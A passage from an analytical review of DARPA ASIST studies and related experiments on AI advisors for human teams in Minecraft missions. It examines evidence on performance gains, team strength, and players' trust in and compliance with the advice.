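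This explanation may be right, but the clusters cannot establish it, because they are based on what teams said while the advisors were already sending messages. If those messages interrupted people and made their conversation worse, that would also put teams with no advisor in better clusters. The researchers argue that their reasoning is not circular because they formed the clusters without using scores, but that does not solve the timing problem. They had also just concluded that AI advisors changed how teams talked, which makes talk a poor guide to how good the teams were beforehand.

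The imbalance is not large either. Teams with no advisor had 57% of their missions in the top three clusters, compared with 42% in the other seven conditions. Only 14 teams had no advisor, so chance could easily produce such a gap.

Pynadath and colleagues reported lower game skill, which is better evidence because players were tested before they received any advice. This supports the idea that their advisor had weaker teams, but it does not show that the no-advisor teams were unusually strong. Researchers could settle the question by adjusting the scores in all eight conditions for players' results on the tests and surveys they took beforehand.

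### Weaker teams or stronger teams?

The University of Central Florida group used those tests and surveys to study who benefited. They rated each player's taskwork potential from sense of direction, video game experience and a timed test of game skills. They rated teamwork potential from a test of reading emotions in photographs of eyes, and from questionnaires about social assertiveness and attitudes to working in groups. Players rated high on either type of potential if they scored above the median on at least two of its three measures, and each team received the rating that most of its members had.

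Bendell and colleagues then compared teams that were high on both ratings (strong teams) with teams that were low on both (weak teams), treating the six AI advisors as one group. The type of advisor had no significant overall effect on score (p = 0.38), but its effect differed between strong and weak teams (p = 0.019). Weak teams scored higher with an AI advisor than with none, and gained about as much as they did from a human advisor. Strong teams scored highest with a human advisor, and AI advisors may have lowered their scores.

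The same analysis provides Study 3's best evidence that advice improved team process. Teams without an advisor lost significantly more time to players getting trapped in collapsing rooms (p = 0.005). Advisors may have prompted engineers to share what they knew about the danger, but the researchers did not trace the effect to particular messages.

These comparisons involve very few teams without an advisor. About 53 teams in the whole experiment fell into the two extreme groups. If such teams were equally common with and without an advisor, the baseline was seven or eight teams, split between strong and weak. One or two unusually bad missions among them could therefore have produced much of the apparent gain for weak teams. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, which the group wrote for a wider audience, says that socially intelligent agents could "significantly enhance team performance", particularly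 in weaker teams, but does not mention the possible harm to strong teams.

Study 4 seemed to favour the opposite kind of team. Teams had to dispose of bombs, each of which needed up to three coloured tools in the right order. A player could carry only two of the three colours, and using the first tool started a 15-second countdown, so a bomb that needed all three colours required a teammate nearby. Teams had ten minutes in the field but could stop the clock by returning to a store to buy tools and plan. The two AI advisors were RITA, from DOLL and MIT, and ATLAS, from Carnegie Mellon.

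*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025), by the same Florida group, analyses 1,095 missions by 276 people. It reports no clear performance benefit compared with "what might be expected from human-only teams". The group describes no condition without an advisor, so the comparison is with an expectation rather than measured scores. The large number of missions does not make up for this. The results are also not independent, because players could return as often as they liked, and one took part in 131 missions.

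The researchers nevertheless write that the advisors had some positive effects, especially on teams high in both taskwork and teamwork potential. Those teams seemed to respond better to suggestions about sharing out work and tools. The researchers give no figures for this, saying that a full analysis of performance was outside the paper's scope. Without unadvised teams for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the advice helped the strong teams or whether they would have shared their tools sensibly anyway.

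Both claims could be true. Weak rescue teams may have needed reminders to share information, while only strong bomb-disposal teams may have had the skill to act on advice about resources. The studies also rated teams differently, since Study 4's measure of taskwork potential left out the test of game skills. But one claim relies on a comparison with only a handful of unadvised teams, and the other has no such comparison, so neither is a sound basis for deciding which teams should get an advisor.

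### The missing test

Researchers could test whether inferences about players' minds make an advisor's messages useful by giving some teams the full advisor and others a version without the inferences, which sends the same kinds of message on a timer or by simple rules. If both versions helped equally, theory of mind would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

No published ASIST study appears to have made this comparison. The six advisors in Study 3 differed in their models, their messages and how often they sent them, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of inference. Bendell and colleagues note that every agent had access to the same surveys, player profiles and game data. They therefore could not determine how the profiles affected the advice, let alone the score.

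The results with a human advisor are a rough test of whether poor inference held the AI advisors back. People had been better than the agents at inferring false beliefs in Study 2, so if inference was the problem, the benefit of a human advisor should have been clearer than it was. This suggests that the problem was something else, perhaps choosing what to say or the limited value of advice to busy players, but 14 teams are too few to be confident.

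A later coach, built outside ASIST, did raise scores. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, randomly assigned people to play with or without the coach, and analysed 30 in each group. Each person worked with a robot teammate on two simple computer tasks. In one, the pair had to carry three boxes to a truck, and they had to lift each box together. Neither could see the whole area or communicate with the other, so the person might walk to one box while the robot walked to another.

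The coach inferred which box each of them was heading for. It then estimated how well the pair would do if they continued, and how well they would do if they agreed on the best plan. When the difference was large enough to justify an interruption, it paused the game and recommended a move. The score in this task was 150 minus one point for every step taken and every interruption. People with the coach averaged 90.8 and people without it 78.6. In the other task, a flood rescue with seven victims, people with the coach saved an average of 6.1 victims and people without it 5.3. The coach interrupted only about four times in the first task and twice in the second.

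A coach could contribute much more in both tasks than in ASIST's missions. Seo and colleagues' coach could see the whole area while the players could not, and it could recommend the best plan. ASIST's advisors did not know where undiscovered victims were, and their teams could talk among themselves. The control group in the *Socratic* experiment had no coach, so the gain may have come from the coach's wider view rather than its inferences about intentions. A much simpler program that told both players at the start which box to lift first could have prevented many of the same mistakes.

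## Did people trust the advisors and follow their advice?

ASIST's researchers asked players what they thought of the advisors, but do not appear to have published how often players followed the advice. In Study 4, players' opinions of the advisors barely depended on how well the team had done. The most direct evidence about following advice comes from two experiments that Aptima and ASU ran using a similar Minecraft rescue task, probably for a separate DARPA project.

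### What acceptance can mean

An advisor in a bomb-disposal mission might tell Red that Blue has started defusing a bomb without the green tool it needs. Red trusts the advisor if she expects the message to be true. She finds the message useful if she had not noticed Blue's problem, and she complies if she goes to help. She treats the advisor as a teammate if she gives it some of the credit or blame for what the team does.

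Red can do any one of these without the others. She may trust a message about the time remaining but not need it, because she has been watching the clock. She may go to help Blue without reading the advisor's message suggesting it, because Blue had already asked her. She may also rely on the advisor without regarding it as a teammate, as drivers do with satellite navigation.

| | Trust | Usefulness | Compliance | Teammate status |
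|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3 | Survey | Survey | Behaviour before and after messages | None reported |
| Study 4 | Survey | Survey | None reported | Inferred from survey |
| Experiment with a person posing as an AI | None reported | None reported | Judged from recordings | None reported |
| Experiment with a rule-based program | Survey, results not reported | Survey, results not reported | Share of advice followed | None reported |

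DARPA set targets for the share of users who would use and trust the agents, but no ASIST publication appears to report that share.

### How players rated the Study 4 advisors

After each bomb-disposal mission, players rated five statements about their advisor on a seven-point scale: its recommendations had improved the team's score, its recommendations had improved the team's coordination, the player felt comfortable depending on it, the player understood its reasons, and it was trustworthy. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* analyses each team's average rating for every statement except the one about understanding the advisor's reasons. None of the statements was about whether the advisor was a teammate.

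Teams with high teamwork potential, a survey-based measure of how well people are likely to cooperate, rated the advisor more favourably on all four statements, and teams with high taskwork potential did so on three. The differences were small, with teamwork potential accounting for 1.1% to 4.0% of the variation in ratings and taskwork potential for 0.6% to 2.1%.

Teamwork potential accounted for 4.0% of the variation in trustworthiness ratings, with high-potential teams rating the advisor about 0.6 points higher on average than low-potential teams. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen team with high teamwork potential would give a higher trust rating than one with low potential about 61% of the time. Teams high on both kinds of potential were especially likely to credit the advisor with improving their score and coordination, but the combination accounted for only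 about another 1% of the variation.

These differences also look more certain than they are, because the statistical tests treat every mission as a separate case, even when the same players return. A player with high potential who liked the advisor and played often would therefore be counted many times. In support of the pattern, *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* reports that the same researchers had found a similar one in the Study 3 rescue missions.

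The researchers expected successful teams to think better of both themselves and their advisor. They tested whether teams with high potential gave better ratings because they scored better. To do this they used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables is explained by a third.

The score accounted for between 33% and 76% of the link for the teams' ratings of themselves, but only 0.3% to 14% for their ratings of the advisor. Adding the score to the analysis explained a further 28% to 40% of the variation in how teams rated themselves, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how they rated the advisor. Even for the statement that the advisor had improved the score, adding the actual score explained only about half a percent more of the variation.

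### Why the score made so little difference

The researchers suggest that players may have seen the advisor as separate from the team and so given it no credit for a success. Players may also not have blamed it for a failure, or may have counted it as a team member but judged it by a different standard than they used for people.

The ratings may also have reflected the players' dispositions. Someone who enjoys working in groups may favourably rate any person or AI that joins one. One of the three measures of teamwork potential is a questionnaire about attitudes to group work, so it may partly measure a tendency to answer such questions favourably. But teamwork potential accounted for so little of the variation in ratings that these particular dispositions cannot be the main explanation. Players' general attitudes to AI might matter more.

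The players' ratings may also have been accurate. Players rated whether the advice had improved their score, not how good the score was. If the advice made little difference, as the performance results suggest, accurate ratings would be low for nearly everyone and would not rise with the score. The higher ratings from strong teams would be accurate only if the advice helped those teams more.

The public data could help to separate these explanations, because many people played repeatedly. If ratings depend on a player's disposition, they should stay about the same whether the mission went well or badly, and whether the advice was good or mistaken. If players hold the advisor responsible, their ratings should change.

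A player who trusts an advisor regardless of its record may keep following bad advice, such as a suggestion to start on a bomb when nobody nearby has the right tools, while a player who distrusts it regardless may ignore a correct warning. Champoux, Klinefelter and colleagues (2022) warn in *Human-system collaboration and communication methods in a synthetic test environment* that both overcompliance and undercompliance can be dangerous in real operations. Experience would normally correct either mistake, but only if people revise their opinion of the advisor. The Florida researchers worry that strong teams may rate their advisors highly even when the advisors are ineffective.

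Study 4 does not establish that people's trust in the advisors was well placed. A team's score is a rough guide to the quality of its advice because it also depends on the team's skill. To find out, researchers would need to judge whether individual messages were correct and compare those judgements with the ratings.

### Pop-up messages and no memory of earlier missions

Advice appeared as text on the player's screen, and players could choose from fixed replies that the advisor had prepared. The researchers did not let players reply in their own words because the advisors could not reliably understand ordinary language in real time.

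If the advisor missed that a player had already given Blue the green tool, for example, she had no way to explain this. A message could also arrive at a bad moment, such as during a bomb's 15-second countdown. The researchers acknowledge that players may have found the messages intrusive or confusing.

The advisors also had no memory of a player's earlier missions. A player on their hundredth mission could get the same simple advice as a beginner, which gave experienced players a reason to think the advisors were out of touch. The lack of memory also made the advisors poor teammates, since people usually learn one another's habits as they work together.

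These limits make the ratings hard to interpret. A low rating might mean that the advisor misjudged the team, or that it judged the team correctly but its message appeared at the wrong time. High ratings from teams with high taskwork potential are ambiguous too, because that measure includes video game experience, and experienced gamers may cope better with text appearing in the middle of a task. The study did not compare interfaces, so it cannot separate acceptance of the advisor from acceptance of its pop-ups. Today's language models can handle free-form replies, and players might respond differently to an advisor they could argue with.

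### Did players do what an advisor suggested?

Pynadath and colleagues compared behaviour before and after each message in Study 3. This is the closest published result within ASIST to a measure of compliance, but it shows only whether behaviour changed, which may have little to do with whether people followed the advice.

For example, their advisor congratulated players who had moved a victim to a treatment area, and in every mission where it did so, players completed activities more often afterwards than before. But the congratulations contained no request, so players had nothing to comply with. The advisor also sent them only after a success. If that success came early in the mission, players could have completed few activities before it.

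*Communication Styles in Human-AI Teams Tasked with Urban Search and Rescue Missions* (Amresh, Cooke and Fouse, 2023) measured compliance more directly. Teams of three played 15-minute rescue missions in which they could switch between the roles of medic, rubble-clearer and searcher. In one experiment, a researcher pretended to be an AI advisor, while in the other the advisor was a program that followed fixed rules. For example, if a medic had not saved anyone for 30 seconds, the program told them to save the victim in a particular room.

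The experiments were probably not part of ASIST. DARPA paid for them under a different contract from the one for ASIST's evaluation. At the time, Aptima and ASU also had a DARPA project called ADAPT (Adaptive Distributed Allocation of Probabilistic Tasks), which Aptima (2020) described as separate from ASIST but closely tied to it. Fouse, who managed ADAPT, told Breaking Defense that the project would have an AI model advise teams in Minecraft (*DARPA Trains AI To Understand Humans*). It would use ASIST's testbed, according to Aptima's *DARPA Contract Extension Fuels Development of Adaptive AI Agents*. The 2023 paper does not name ADAPT, but its opening repeats a sentence from the 2020 announcement almost word for word.

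Neither advisor used machine theory of mind the way ASIST's agents did, so the results are evidence about how players respond to advice in this kind of game, regardless of what produces it.

#### Instructions or information

The researcher posing as an AI advised 54 people in 18 teams. Some messages explicitly told players what to do, such as go to the library or switch to the medic's role. Others gave information that might influence a choice, for example that nobody had cleared the rubble on the right side of the building. Two people then judged from recordings whether players had tried to follow the advice, failed to follow it, or begun discussing it.

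Players followed advice more often when it was given as information than as instructions. Amresh and colleagues give no percentages, but the difference was statistically significant across 138 responses (p < 0.01), and their test implies a moderate association, about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The form of a wider test, on 353 responses, implies a third style of message, which they do not describe.

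The researchers suggest that players may have trusted the advisor to know the state of the map, but not enough to take orders from it. Most players were also experienced gamers, who may have preferred their own judgement. Both explanations are plausible, but the way compliance was scored may also have contributed. It is much easier to tell whether a player went to the library when told to than whether they followed a message that more of the map needs exploring. A player who was going to explore anyway would seem to have followed that message.

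#### Unasked or on request

The rule-based program advised only four teams, or 12 people, who played repeatedly over several weeks. For half of the experiment, it sent advice whenever one of its rules applied, and for the other half, only when a player asked. Champoux and colleagues, who presented the design in 2022, defined compliance as taking the suggested action within a set time. This also counts players who would have taken the action anyway.

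| | Advice sent unasked or on request |
|---|---|
| Messages per game | 26.4 unasked, 6.8 on request |
| Share of messages followed | No significant difference (p = 0.22) |
| Victims saved | No significant difference (p = 0.59) |

Amresh and colleagues do not report the share itself, so it could have been 20% or 80%. With only 12 people, the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a modest gap between the two shares. The number of games is also uncertain. Four teams would have played 96 games at 24 each, or 144 at the 36 each in the 2022 plan, but the reported tests imply 149.

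After each session, players answered survey questions about how helpful the program was and whether they would trust it in future. Champoux and colleagues planned to compare these answers with compliance, which would have shown whether the players who trusted the program were the ones who followed its advice, but the 2023 paper does not report that comparison. It does say that the recordings and players' comments showed signs of boredom and frustration, and that about halfway through, several teams refused to change a strategy they considered good enough.

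Players followed a similar share of the advice whether or not they had asked for it. They therefore followed far more in total when the program sent it unasked, but they saved no more victims. Champoux and colleagues raise the possibility that the teams were already close to the best score they could get. Much of the advice may instead have been for things that made little difference.
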